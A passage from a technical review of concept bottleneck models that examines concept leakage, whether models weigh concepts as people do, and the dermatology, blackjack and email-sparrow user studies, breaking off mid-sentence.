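| Standard, all human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.77 / 0.96 | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.69 |
| Standard, 340 images | 0.77 / 0.94 | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.63 |
| Label-free | 0.57 / 0.96 | 0.58 / 0.99 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.67 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.98 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.60 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.98 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.82 / 0.80 |
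| VH-CBM with DINOv3 | 0.89 / 0.98 | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.88 |

VH-CBM predicted concepts better than the models with machine labels on all four datasets, and by a large margin on Shapes3D and Derma. Its probabilities were also much closer to the actual frequencies of the concepts, so a user could more reasonably read a value of 0.6 as a 60% chance that the concept is present. These gains may come more from the human labels than from the Gaussian process, because with DINOv3's embeddings, a plain linear classifier trained on the same number of labelled images did as well as VH-CBM or better on CelebA and Derma.

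The results on CUB probably overstate how well the method works. Photographs of one species tend to have similar embeddings and share concept labels, so recognising the species is again enough to predict the labels.

Even when a model predicts concepts better, its answers may still depend on other information. On CelebA, VH-CBM predicted gender slightly better than the fully labelled standard model, although its concepts were less accurate and much less disentangled (0.40 to 0.43, versus 0.75). Information beyond the named concepts could explain the better gender predictions, but Debole and colleagues did not report leakage for VH-CBM.

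## Whether the model weighs concepts as people do

Even if a model predicts every concept from the right evidence and without leakage, its label predictor may combine the concepts differently from how its users would. Ordinary training fits the label predictor's weights to the annotated answers, not to anyone's task model.

Often, many sets of weights predict them equally well. Suppose again that bone spurs at two sites always appear together, and that a linear label predictor computes the score

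w₁ · c₁ + w₂ · c₂

from them. Only the sum w₁ + w₂ then affects the answer. Weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 3 and −1 all give the same predictions, although the last pair treats the second spur as a sign of health. Which pair the model learns depends on details such as the penalty on large weights. A penalty on squared weights favours 1 and 1, while a penalty on the number of non-zero weights favours 2 and 0.

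Concept weights also depend on the data used to fit them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained the same scene classifier twice, fitting concept weights to its predictions on two different collections of annotated photographs. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstands, goals and ice rinks with one collection, but were playthings and roads with the other. These explanations were produced after training and were not part of a bottleneck, but a linear label predictor gets its weights from the same kind of fitting.

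A person's rule may also not be a weighted sum. Knee grade 2, for instance, requires both bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, but a weighted sum can assign that grade to a knee with large spurs at all four sites and a normal joint space. People also make exceptions, such as ignoring plumage colour in a young bird, and they rarely consider as many as 112 features. A more flexible label predictor can represent exceptions, but people can't read its rule from a list of weights.

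### Ways to compare a model with a person

Researchers can compare a model with people by changing one concept, computing how much the model's score changes, and asking people how much the same change would shift their own opinion. This would be better than the most direct comparison, between people's ratings of each concept's importance and the model's weights, because raw weights depend on the scale of the concept values and can be almost arbitrary when concepts occur together.

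Yuksekgonul and colleagues informally compared the weights in their skin lesion model with published medical knowledge rather than users' statements. The model gave its largest weights for "malignant" to blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks, and its largest weights for "benign" to typical pigment networks, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules. Dermatologists interpret these signs in the same way. The comparison covers which diagnosis the most influential concepts support, but not their relative importance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also warn that the weights may not reflect causal effects.

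A researcher can also ask people which concepts they would use and compare their choices with the model's. This is easier for participants, but it doesn't measure how they would combine the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga similarly compared two models by counting how many of their top-five weights they shared.

Finally, people can try to predict the model's answer. This tests how well they understand the model, not whether it matches their own understanding of the task. To test for a match, researchers would have to give people the concept values instead of the image and ask for their own answer, because people and the model can agree on an image's label for other reasons.

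### Which concepts people choose

Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, compared people's selections with a model's on the CUB bird photographs. They first needed a label predictor that works with any subset of the concepts. Setting unused concepts to zero would not be enough, because zero also means "absent". They therefore gave the label predictor a second list, *m*, which contains 1 for each concept in use and 0 for the others. Its input is

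(c ⊙ m, m),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Training used a new random *m* for each batch of examples, so the label predictor learned to work with subsets of every size.

An algorithm chooses a subset of concepts for each photograph. It starts with all 28 groups of bird concepts, such as wing colour, and repeatedly removes the group whose removal leaves the model most certain of its answer. With six groups left, the model identified 76.1% of the birds, about the same as the 75.3% with all 28. Most of the groups were therefore redundant for the model, as one would expect when every photograph of a species has the same concept labels.

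Barker and colleagues then recruited 30 people in the United States through an online platform. Each participant looked at 30 photographs and ticked every concept they thought relevant for predicting the species. The number of concepts they ticked varied widely between people and between photographs. When several people judged the same photograph, their selections differed by 9.6 concepts on average, so the label predictor had no single human task model to match.

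The researchers next gave the model only the concepts participants had chosen. It was less accurate than with the same number of randomly chosen concepts, however many were used, and far less accurate than with the algorithm's selections. Participants often chose shape and bill length, which the algorithm rarely selected. Participants seldom chose the colour of the nape or the underside of the tail, and some said they struggled to understand such concepts.

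The participants may still have been right about birds. As Barker and colleagues point out, the test measures how informative a concept is for the model, which may differ from how informative it is for a person. The encoder learned from species-level labels, so it can often predict the right nape colour from a photograph that hides the nape, which a person could do only by already knowing the species. A colour with many options also distinguishes more species than a bill length recorded in only a few categories. The participants may not have known much about birds, and experts might have chosen differently.

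### How many concepts people can use

People need to understand a model's rule before they can compare it with their own. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Three groups saw ten photographs of scenes, each with a list of concepts, and marked which concepts were present. The list had 8, 16 or 32 concepts, depending on the group. The interface used these marks to compute a score for each of four scene types, with weights fitted to a classifier's predictions. Participants then chose the scene type they thought the classifier had predicted. A fourth group saw example images of each scene type instead of concepts.

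| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Classifier's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Guessing would give a score of 25%. The researchers used only photographs for which the true concepts led to the classifier's answer, so a participant who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. Participants' errors therefore came from misjudging which concepts were present. The advantage over example images was small relative to the spread of scores within each group, which had a standard deviation of more than 20 percentage points.

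For the concept groups, the last column gives how often the scene with the highest score, based on each participant's marks, was correct. The figures show that a person who follows the model's rule exactly will often get a different answer from the model, because the person marks different concepts as present than the model does. They don't show whether anyone understood the weights, because the interface applied them.

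In the second part, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and could see what share of the classifier's answers each explanation accounted for. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, far fewer than the 112 in the standard bird models. Participants were choosing how long they wanted an explanation to be, and they may use fewer features when they recognise a scene themselves.

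A short list is not enough if the concepts on it are wrong. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, studied models that use only a few concepts for each image. They proposed a score that combines three proportions: sparsity *S*, the share of concepts that are inactive; precision *P*, the share of active concepts that the annotations confirm; and accuracy *A*, the share of correct answers. The score is their harmonic mean,

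Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A),

which is low if any of the three is low. In one comparison on birds, the model with the most accurate answers identified 83.2% of the species, but only 15% of its active concepts were correct. The model with the highest Clarity identified 77.5%, and 54% of its active concepts were correct.

They then asked 50 people to judge 30 images each. Participants saw the model's active concepts and how much each had contributed to the answer, and rated how likely the answer was to be right. A model's trust score was its average rating. Trust correlated with Clarity at 0.97 and with precision alone at 0.94. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.47, which was not statistically significant. The reported significance levels imply that these correlations cover only eight models, so the small difference between Clarity and precision is weak evidence that Clarity tracks trust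 better.

People apparently trusted models whose displayed concepts were correct, whether or not the answers were correct. That is a reasonable response to the concept values, but it is weak evidence that the models match how anyone understands the task. The display included each concept's contribution, and the analysis did not separate how trust was affected by a wrong concept and by a correct concept with a surprising weight. Panousis and Marcos also report trust rather than how often the participants' judgements were right.

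### Removing concepts that look wrong

If people can recognise a bad rule, they should be able to improve it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this with nine tasks in which the training photographs of one class always contained something irrelevant. For example, every keyboard appeared with a cat. The test photographs of keyboards had no cats, so a model that relied on cats to recognise keyboards would do badly.

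Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, and chose which to remove. The program then set the chosen concepts' weights to zero. Participants removed 3.65 concepts on average and took 34 seconds per task. They did not see the model's accuracy until they had finished.

Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, later repeated the study. The table shows accuracy in both versions. Random removal took out as many concepts as each user did. Greedy removal took out the same number, but used the test results to choose the best concept to remove at each step.

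| Concepts removed | Original study | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 82.2% |
| At random | 60.4% | 74.1% |
| By users | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Greedily, using test results | 74.0% | 74.7% |

In the original study, users achieved more than 80% of the greedy procedure's improvement without seeing any test images. They knew that a cat is not part of a keyboard, which the training photographs could not have shown. In the reproduction, users' choices of which concepts to remove lowered accuracy by nine percentage points, slightly worse than random removal. According to the reproduction's published abstract (2024), the original paper's other main claims generally held, but its claim about model editing did not.

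The reproduction does not show that people choose badly. Even the greedy procedure lowered accuracy, so nobody could have helped much by removing that many concepts. The reproduction's unedited model was also 20 percentage points more accurate than the original study's, and may have relied less on the irrelevant objects. The researchers' own edits support this explanation. In the original study, removing the concept known to be irrelevant raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and to 75.0% when they also scaled up the remaining weights. In the reproduction, accuracy stayed at 86.4% with or without the scaling. The benefit of human editing therefore seems to depend on whether the model has learned a bad rule, and only one study provides evidence that people can repair such a rule.

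Setting a concept's weight to zero doesn't change the other weights, which the model learned together with it. Retraining would adjust them, but not necessarily as the user wants. If the user removed "cat" but kept "whiskers", the retrained model could rely on "whiskers" instead. Barker and colleagues give a similar warning about removing sensitive attributes, since other concepts may be highly correlated with them.

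*Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) derives a way to approximate the retrained model without retraining. The method first estimates how the encoder would change without the training loss for the removed concepts, then adjusts the label predictor. It aims to match a model trained on the shorter list of concepts, so the new weights still depend on the data rather than on the user's beliefs.

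### Building expert knowledge into the rule

Developers can restrict a rule before training instead of repairing it afterwards. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) let an expert specify which concepts may influence which answers. A table assigns each pair of concept and answer a 1 if the concept may influence the answer directly, and a 0 otherwise. The network blocks every connection marked 0. A second table of the same kind controls which concepts may influence other concepts.

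One of the datasets contains small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. The expert's links allow the score for "T-shirt" to depend directly on the concept "tops" but not on "shoes", and the broader concept "clothes" affects it only through "tops". With eight concepts, a label predictor that received the true values was 60% accurate, partly because the concepts do not distinguish T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. A standard model with soft concepts reached 91.2%, so it must have used leaked information. The model restricted to the expert's links scored 57.1%, which suggests that those links closed off most of the routes for leakage.

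Kalampalikis and colleagues removed the links in turn to find out which mattered. When they kept only the links between concepts, with no rule making some concepts mutually exclusive, accuracy rose to 90.3%. When they kept only the links from concepts to answers, it stayed at about 57%. They count only accuracy above 60% as leakage, so a score of zero does not rule out leakage, but the difference between 90% and 57% is large enough to be convincing.

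The restriction can reduce accuracy. In identifying species from the bird photographs, the restricted model was 71.1% accurate, compared with 73.8% for the standard one. Adding unnamed values raised accuracy to 72.9% on the bird photographs and 92.4% on the clothing pictures, but the answers then depended partly on information outside the expert's rule. To limit this, Kalampalikis and colleagues switch off all the unnamed values at random during training, so that the model has to learn to use the concepts as well.

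When an expert specifies which concepts a model may link to its prediction, training still determines how much each concept matters and in which direction. The model could use only the permitted links and still count a bone spur as a sign of health.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes models meant to reflect the actual causes of an outcome rather than an expert's beliefs. Its example is a model that bases a diagnosis of lung cancer on smoking and coughing. A user might wrongly infer that suppressing the cough would reduce the risk of cancer. A causal model would treat smoking, but not coughing, as a possible cause of cancer.

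The method first uses an algorithm to find links between concepts in the data. Data alone often cannot show which of two linked concepts causes the other, so the method uses a language model with access to relevant documents to choose the direction or remove the link as spurious. It queries the model ten times per question and uses the most frequent answer. The label predictor then computes each concept from its direct causes.

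On five simulated datasets with known causal graphs, the number of wrong links ranged from one in a graph with eight true links to 22 in a graph with 66. An expert who trusted such a graph would sometimes learn false causes. Standard concept bottleneck models do worse on this measure because they treat every concept as a direct cause of the answer.

A better graph can help a model use the right concepts to predict labels, but it does not make up for badly grounded concepts. In an experiment with coloured digits, all odd digits were green in the training pictures, and all even digits were green in the test pictures. The language model removed the link between colour and being odd, so the label predictor learned to use the digit itself. Once the researchers entered the correct digits, the model was right about 90% of the time and improved more than any other model. Without this correction,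 every model failed because the encoders had learned to use colour.

This model's rule is also difficult to compare with a person's. A separate network recalculates the weights for every image, so two images with the same concept values can get different answers. A person could compare the fixed graph with their own beliefs about what causes what, but the relative importance of the causes changes from image to image.

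### When the person is wrong

A mismatch may come from an error in the person's understanding rather than in the model. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with someone who believes that the Earth is flat. This person describes places by their distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole, and expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But a traveller who goes deep underground can get closer to both. An accurate model would appear to contradict the person's concepts until the person added depth as a third concept.

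To detect such cases, the method looks for a hidden concept among the network's internal features. It measures the similarity of each pair among the two known concepts and the hidden one, taking into account only differences that affect the answer. The three are frustrated if

(similarity of 1 and 2) · (similarity of 1 and 3) · (similarity of 2 and 3) < 0.

In the example, the two distances oppose each other and both decrease with depth, so all three similarities and their product are negative.

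Frustration can limit the accuracy of a model that has only the known concepts. For normally distributed concepts and an answer that depends on their weighted sum, the best possible accuracy is

1/2 + (1/π) · arctan √[(T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + σ²)].

T₁ is the information about the answer in the known concepts. T₃ is the information about the hidden concepts that the known ones reveal, and T₄ is the part they do not reveal. σ² is the label noise. T₂ is positive if the hidden concepts' influence reinforces that of the known ones and negative if it opposes it. If T₁ is 1, T₃ is 0.25 and the denominator is 1, the best accuracy is 81% when T₂ is 0.4 but 69% when T₂ is −0.4, although the known concepts are the same. In simulations, frustration also made the models predict the known concepts less accurately.

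Parisini and colleagues tested the method on sarcastic headlines and on photographs of gulls and terns. In the headlines, positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but strong sentiment goes with both. When they added the strength of sentiment as a third concept, the measured frustration between the first two fell. Adding a wing pattern had the same effect for the birds. Both results were only just significant (p = 0.049), and they come from ten training runs that shared most of their data. The human concepts came from annotations or a sentiment classifier, and nobody asked people how they thought the concepts were related. The tests therefore don't show whether such a result would change a person's mind, or whether it should.

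One reason to make a model's rule match its user's is that users can then anticipate its answers without learning a second set of rules, and correcting a concept will have the effect they expect. People also know things that a model cannot learn from the training data, as with the cats and keyboards, and they may have ethical reasons to restrict a rule. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* describes an invented hiring task in which attractiveness affected the decision only through a biased judgement of who was qualified. Fixing that judgement removed the influence of attractiveness in the causal model, but not in the standard models.

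But a model that copies a user's mistaken belief will make the same mistakes as the user. If a radiologist and a model both overrate bone spurs, the model's explanations will look right to the radiologist when both are wrong. A model that weighted bone spurs differently would give the radiologist a reason to look again. A single model also can't match all its users if they disagree as much as Barker and colleagues' participants did.

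How much it matters that a model weighs concepts as people do depends on what makes an answer correct. Radiologists define the knee grade by bone spurs and joint space, so a model that departs from their definition is using the wrong rule, even if its grades are usually right. A bird's species does not depend on how people recognise it, and a model may have found a better rule than theirs. In that case, users need to understand how the model works, including where it weighs features differently from them, more than they need it to match their beliefs.

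## Whether people and the model agree: the dermatology and blackjack studies

Comparing a model's weights with a person's opinions shows little about what happens when the two work on the same case. Furby and colleagues studied this in two experiments for a 2025 paper on human-machine collaboration. In one, clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with a concept bottleneck model as a second opinion. In the other, the players were mostly university staff and students, and a model suggested moves in blackjack. Many participants could correct the model's concepts themselves, whereas a program made the corrections in earlier simulations.

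The paper concludes that concepts and interventions bring people's answers closer to the model's, but that people and models reason differently. The evidence for both conclusions is weaker than it first appears. Furby's doctoral thesis, *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), reports the same experiments in more detail.

### The two experiments

The 12 clinicians were doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each looked at ten photographs and decided whether they showed malignant melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model had learned 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", from the SkinCon dataset. In testing, it predicted 91.2% of concepts and 88.5% of answers correctly, but it was right about only seven of the ten photographs in the experiment.

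All the clinicians saw the model's diagnosis, its concept predictions and a slider for each concept. They could move a slider anywhere between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), and the model immediately recomputed its diagnosis. Half also saw an attribution heat map for each concept.

In blackjack, players try to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. Each of the 104 participants played 15 games, the first without a model. On each turn they could hit (take another card), stand (keep their hand) or surrender (give up for a smaller loss). The model took a picture of the cards as input and predicted concepts such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. It then used these concepts to compute the best move according to a published strategy guide.

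Furby and colleagues trained two blackjack models. The accurate one predicted 99.8% of concepts and 98.9% of moves correctly. They trained the other with differently designed aces and sevens, so it often misread those cards in the games. It predicted 96.4% of concepts and 81.3% of moves correctly. The paper's discussion mistakenly reports the concept accuracies as move accuracies, and the thesis repeats the mistake. This makes the inaccurate model look much better at blackjack than it was.

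Four groups of 13 people played with each model. The first group saw only the suggested move, and the second also saw three concepts. The third saw all the concepts with sliders, and the fourth had heat maps as well. The groups with sliders therefore differed from the three-concept group both in how much they saw and in what they could edit.

Many people never moved the sliders. Seven of the 12 clinicians made a total of 93 edits across 32 of the 120 diagnoses. Of the 52 players with sliders, 23 made a total of 243 edits across 60 moves. The researchers counted an edit as an error correction if the person changed that concept only once and moved the slider almost to one end. They counted all other edits as exploration. By this rule, about half of the clinicians' edits and a third of the players' edits were corrections. The rule is rough, since a hesitant correction to 0.8 counts as exploration.

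### Three ways to count agreement

A person who edits concepts may see several predictions from the model before choosing a label. Furby and colleagues therefore measured how the person's label agreed with the model's first prediction, with its last prediction, and with any of its predictions.

| Decisions | First answer | Last answer | Any answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, without edits (88) | 81.8% | – | 81.8% |
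| Clinicians, with edits (32) | 65.6% | 65.6% | 78.1% |
| Players, without edits | 77.1% | – | 77.1% |
| Players, with edits (60) | 76.7% | 83.3% | 86.7% |

The paper reports that interventions raised agreement in blackjack from 77.1% to 86.7% (p = 0.041). But the first figure counts matches with a single model answer, while the second counts matches with any of several, so agreement can rise even if the person ignores the extra answers. The skin task is an extreme case because it has only two diagnoses. Once an edit flips the model's diagnosis, whatever the clinician chooses counts as agreement.

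Players agreed with the model's first answer about equally often whether or not they edited its concepts. The whole increase in agreement comes from six moves where the player chose what the model had suggested only after an edit.

Agreement with the last answer was also higher, at 83.3%, and counting several answers cannot explain that. However, the thesis assumed that people would keep editing until they agreed with the model's answer. If a player wants to stand and moves the sliders until the model's answer is also to stand, they agree because the model's answer changed, not because theirs did.

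For the clinicians, the paper reports the opposite effect, with more agreement where they made no edits (p = 0.03). This p-value fits the figures for first answers, which are 81.8% without edits and 65.6% with them. On the measure the paper uses for blackjack, the difference for clinicians is less than four percentage points and far from significant. So the two studies seem to conflict partly because the paper measures agreement differently in each.

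Furby and colleagues suggest that editing helped the clinicians trust the model appropriately, since 65.6% is close to the model's 70% accuracy on these photographs. A simpler explanation is that clinicians edited concepts when they already doubted the diagnosis. The clinicians chose when to edit, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

Similar percentages are also poor evidence of appropriate trust. A clinician could agree with the model on seven of the ten photographs, including all three it got wrong. Separate agreement rates for the model's correct and incorrect diagnoses would be more informative, and they can be estimated from the published totals, assuming that clinicians could choose only between the two diagnoses. Clinicians agreed with the model's first answer 77.5% of the time and were right 78.3% of the time, which implies that they agreed with about 90% of its correct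 diagnoses and about half of its wrong ones. They distinguished correct diagnoses from wrong ones fairly well, but the concepts may not have helped them do so.

The statistical tests are also lenient. They were one-tailed, meaning they tested for a difference in only one direction. For the clinicians, that direction was the opposite of the thesis's prediction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, and none of the paper's significant results would stay below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper reports about ten tests and mentions no correction for running so many.

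The tests of agreement also seem to treat every decision as independent, because a calculation that assumes independence gives p-values close to the reported ones. But each person made many decisions, so one player's habits could be counted many times. The later studies by Bogani and colleagues, with 705 participants, used statistical models that account for repeated decisions by the same person.

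### Whether agreement is a sign of trust

Furby and colleagues treat agreement as a proxy for trust, as some earlier studies do. But the experiment did not ask for the clinicians' own diagnoses before showing them the model's, so it can't show how often they deferred to it. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) uses two measures that help to separate deference from independent agreement:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI / all decisions

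switch fraction = decisions switched to the AI's answer / decisions with initial disagreement.

Two clinicians can have the same agreement fraction even though the model influenced only one of them. Suppose each ends up agreeing with the model on eight of ten photographs. The first reached all eight diagnoses alone and didn't switch on the two where she disagreed, so her switch fraction is 0 out of 2. The second initially disagreed on six and switched on four of them, so his is 4 out of 6.

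Even switching measures reliance rather than trust. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants' trust scores were 5.5% higher on trials where they switched their answer, while their reliance scores were 33.1% higher. People may follow advice they don't particularly trust if they have no better idea. According to the thesis, the blackjack and dermatology studies did not collect trust ratings.

Another problem arises when the model is much better at the task than people are. Furby and colleagues support their measure by citing Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting deception, which Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) discuss in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. The AI in that experiment was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so anything that made people accept its answers more often would improve their accuracy. The information participants received made them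 more willing to accept the AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

The accurate blackjack model had a similar advantage over players, who chose the right move only 74.4% of the time without it. Zhang and colleagues instead picked a task that people and the AI did about equally well. Some of their participants had to decide whether to delegate a case to the AI without seeing its answer, which is a stricter test of trust.

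### Whether people made better decisions

The table shows how often blackjack players chose the move that the strategy guide recommends. For the groups with sliders, it separates players who edited concepts at least once from those who never did.

| What players had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and three concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
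| All concepts and sliders, never edited | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| All concepts and sliders, edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and heat maps, never edited | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and heat maps, edited | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Players who saw three concepts were more accurate than those who saw only the suggested move (p = 0.042). They also agreed with the model more often (p = 0.036). Agreement was 84.5% versus 79.8% for the accurate model, and 73.9% versus 70.4% for the inaccurate one. These are the study's most useful comparisons, because the players did not choose what they saw. But a displayed hand total also saves a player from adding up the cards, so the concepts could have helped without improving players' understanding of the model.

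Players who edited concepts were not significantly more accurate than those who had sliders but didn't use them (p = 0.195). The published table gives 83.3% for all players who edited and 84.7% for all who did not, but these two rows are probably swapped. Every group of editors scored above 83.3%, so their average can't be that low. The thesis's breakdown by type of move also suggests a swap, because it shows editors surrendering correctly 21.4% of the time, although no group of editors ever surrendered correctly. Two other rows in the table, meant to cover everyone who used each model, repeat the results of the players who saw only suggested moves.

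Some of the accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. If a model is right 98.9% of the time, a player's agreement with it and the player's accuracy can differ by at most 1.1 percentage points on the same moves. In the three-concept group with the accurate model, they differed by 6.5 points. The paper averages accuracy by player and agreement by move, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The gap may also arise because the model could answer "bust" for a hand over 21, which players could not choose. The thesis's accuracy figures by skill level don't fit the overall average of 83.6% either, since nine of the ten are above 89%.

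Furby and colleagues conclude that editing led players to trust the accurate model too much, because their agreement with it rose but their accuracy did not. This model's original suggestions were almost always right, so too much trust could do harm only if players followed suggestions that their edits had made worse. Players edited this model's concepts on only 20 moves, and its first suggestion was correct on all of them. They chose that suggestion on 17 moves. On two of the other three, they chose a move that the model suggested only after their edits, and these two mistakes are the only evidence of excessive trust on the edited moves.

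Editing made almost no difference to the clinicians' accuracy (78.6% with editing, 78.0% without). Clinicians with heat maps scored 81.7% and those without scored 75.0%, but with six people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). The study didn't measure the clinicians' accuracy without the model, so it can't show whether the model helped them.

### When people made the corrections

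Furby and colleagues compared the accuracy of the model's answers on the same cases before and after people corrected its concepts. They also checked whether the corrections made the concepts more accurate. The results differed between the experiments.

Clinicians who had sliders but no heat maps made the concepts more accurate, though the model's diagnoses did not improve. Among clinicians who had heat maps, neither concept precision nor the model's diagnoses clearly changed.

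Corrections to the inaccurate blackjack model increased precision by 15 to 20 percentage points, and the accuracy of its suggested moves stayed the same or improved. Very few moves had more than four edits, so the results for those moves are unreliable. With the accurate model, both the concepts and the suggested moves got slightly worse, which was almost inevitable because every suggestion on those hands had been right before the edits.

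The researchers infer that the models are "mostly not aligned to the concepts participants are adjusting". They think people corrected the concepts that mattered to them, while the models based their answers on other concepts. They cite Barker and colleagues, whose participants chose concepts that were less informative for the model. But the argument depends on concepts improving without answers improving, and this pattern clearly appears only among the clinicians without heat maps. Four of these six clinicians edited concepts, in 27 diagnoses. In blackjack, correcting a model that misread the cards tended to help, as it had in the simulations by Koh and colleagues.

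Even those four clinicians' edits have other possible explanations. The researchers classed 34 of the 82 edits as exploratory, so the clinicians may not have been trying to correct the model when they made them. The display also put the concepts with the highest predicted values first and the rest further down a scrolling list, so the clinicians may have edited concepts because they were at the top of the screen, rather than because they judged them the most important.

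Only 12 of the 82 edits changed the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model was not sensitive to these concepts, but this doesn't mean the clinicians would have weighed them differently. A clinician might correct "brown" because it is wrong and still think it hardly matters for the diagnosis. The model may also have been so far from changing its diagnosis that one important correction wasn't enough.

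Even with the true concepts, the model might have made the wrong diagnosis. Its label predictor had learned to separate malignant from benign lesions of many kinds, and the 22 concepts may not be enough to tell melanoma from seborrhoeic keratosis. Running the predictor on the annotated concepts for the ten photographs would test this, but the paper does not report doing so. If the predictor still made the same mistakes, a clinician's corrections to the concepts could not be expected to fix them.

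Finally, the sliders allowed values that were not in the label predictor's training data. It was trained on true concepts, which are either 0 or 1, but a clinician who thought a lesion was probably scaly might set "scale" to 0.7. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) studies such corrections on handwritten digits and on bird photographs that people relabelled with degrees of certainty. It reports that concept-based models have trouble with uncertain corrections and that training on uncertain labels may help. The thesis also mentions that edited concept values are often unlike the training data, and proposes training future models on simulated human corrections.

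### What the players believed about blackjack

The players' moves, rather than their edits, are the best evidence of a mismatch in task models. The accurate model almost always follows the strategy guide, so a player who disagrees with the model has usually departed from the guide or misread the cards. Across all the groups with a model, players followed the guide on 90.8% of the hands where the correct move was to hit, but on only 78.8% of those where it was to stand. They rarely surrendered when they should have, perhaps because no money was at stake. One player wrote that the model "did not fit into my existing strategies for the game".

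These results suggest that some players followed different rules from the model, but they don't show which concepts those players weighed differently. For example, a player with a total of 16 might hit when the dealer's card is a 6, although the usual advice is to stand because the dealer is likely to go over 21. The player may not know that the dealer's card matters, or may know it and enjoy the risk. Agreement is just as ambiguous, since a player who always hits below 17 will often make the same move as the model without considering the dealer's card.

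The dermatology study shows even less about task models, because it recorded the clinicians' diagnoses but not the features behind them. After each diagnosis, the clinicians said whether the model's suggestion or its concepts had influenced them, and early on they mostly said neither had. In their final comments, a third questioned the usefulness or meaning of the concepts. This may be a more basic problem than different weights, since people can't compare their reasoning with a model's if they are unsure what its concepts mean.

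### What people learned about the models

There is better evidence that people learned something about how the models behave. At the end, players could comment freely on the AI. Two of the 13 people who saw only the inaccurate model's suggested moves described part of its fault, as did two of the 13 who also saw three concepts, seven of the 13 with sliders, and five of the 13 with sliders and heat maps. Nobody identified the whole fault, which affected both aces and sevens, and several people wrongly concluded that the model could not add.

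The sliders may not be why people noticed misread cards, because the groups that had them also saw every concept. A player can notice a misread card by comparing the list of concepts with the cards on the table. The comments were also voluntary, so some people may have noticed more than they wrote.

The clinicians and players made fewer edits as the experiments went on, which Furby and colleagues interpret as people building a mental model of the system. They acknowledge that the novelty may have worn off instead. But players kept making about two edits per move when the model had misread something, so they were evidently still paying attention. Noticing a wrong concept is easier, though, than knowing how it will affect the model's answer.

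Participants also rated ten statements about the explanations, such as whether they had understood them. These ratings are hard to interpret because players who saw only the accurate model's suggestions gave an overall score of 0.74 out of 1, the same as several groups who saw concepts.

Players who edited concepts gave lower ratings than players who had sliders but did not edit, which the paper takes as another sign of mismatch. The paper's table probably understates this difference, because its column for non-editors repeats the figures for another group. For finding no inconsistencies between explanations, editors gave 2.96 out of 5. The table lists 3.42 for non-editors, but its other columns imply about 3.9. The difference need not come from a conflict between human and machine reasoning, since players made about two thirds of their edits on the model that misread cards.

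The thesis acknowledges that the study did not ask people to predict the models' outputs, which would have tested their mental models more directly. For example, one player noticed that the AI "seemed to always assume an ace was 1". If that player had understood how the error affects the model's moves, they could have predicted that it would suggest hitting on an ace and a nine, because it would count the hand as 10 instead of 20.

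## Whether seeing and editing concepts helps people decide

Agreement between a person and a model doesn't show that concepts are useful, because both can agree on a wrong answer. A more practical test is whether concepts help people make better decisions. Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments, with 705 participants after exclusions, that compared showing people concepts with showing them only a label and with giving them no help.

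### Emails and sparrows

In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each experiment had four groups: one had no support, one saw only the model's label, one saw the label and the model's concepts, and one could also edit those concepts. Everyone judged ten items without feedback. The model was right about eight of the ten, so someone who always accepted its answer would have scored 80%.

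Both models had six concepts, three supporting each answer. For example, "time pressure" suggested that an email was fraudulent, while "reply request" suggested that it was legitimate. Each concept appeared as a box, which was blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it had not. People edited a concept by clicking its box.

The sparrow model is simple enough to write out. The two species have opposite labels for all six concepts, so the penalty on large weights in training makes the six weights equal in size. The model answers "Savannah" if the following sum is zero or more:

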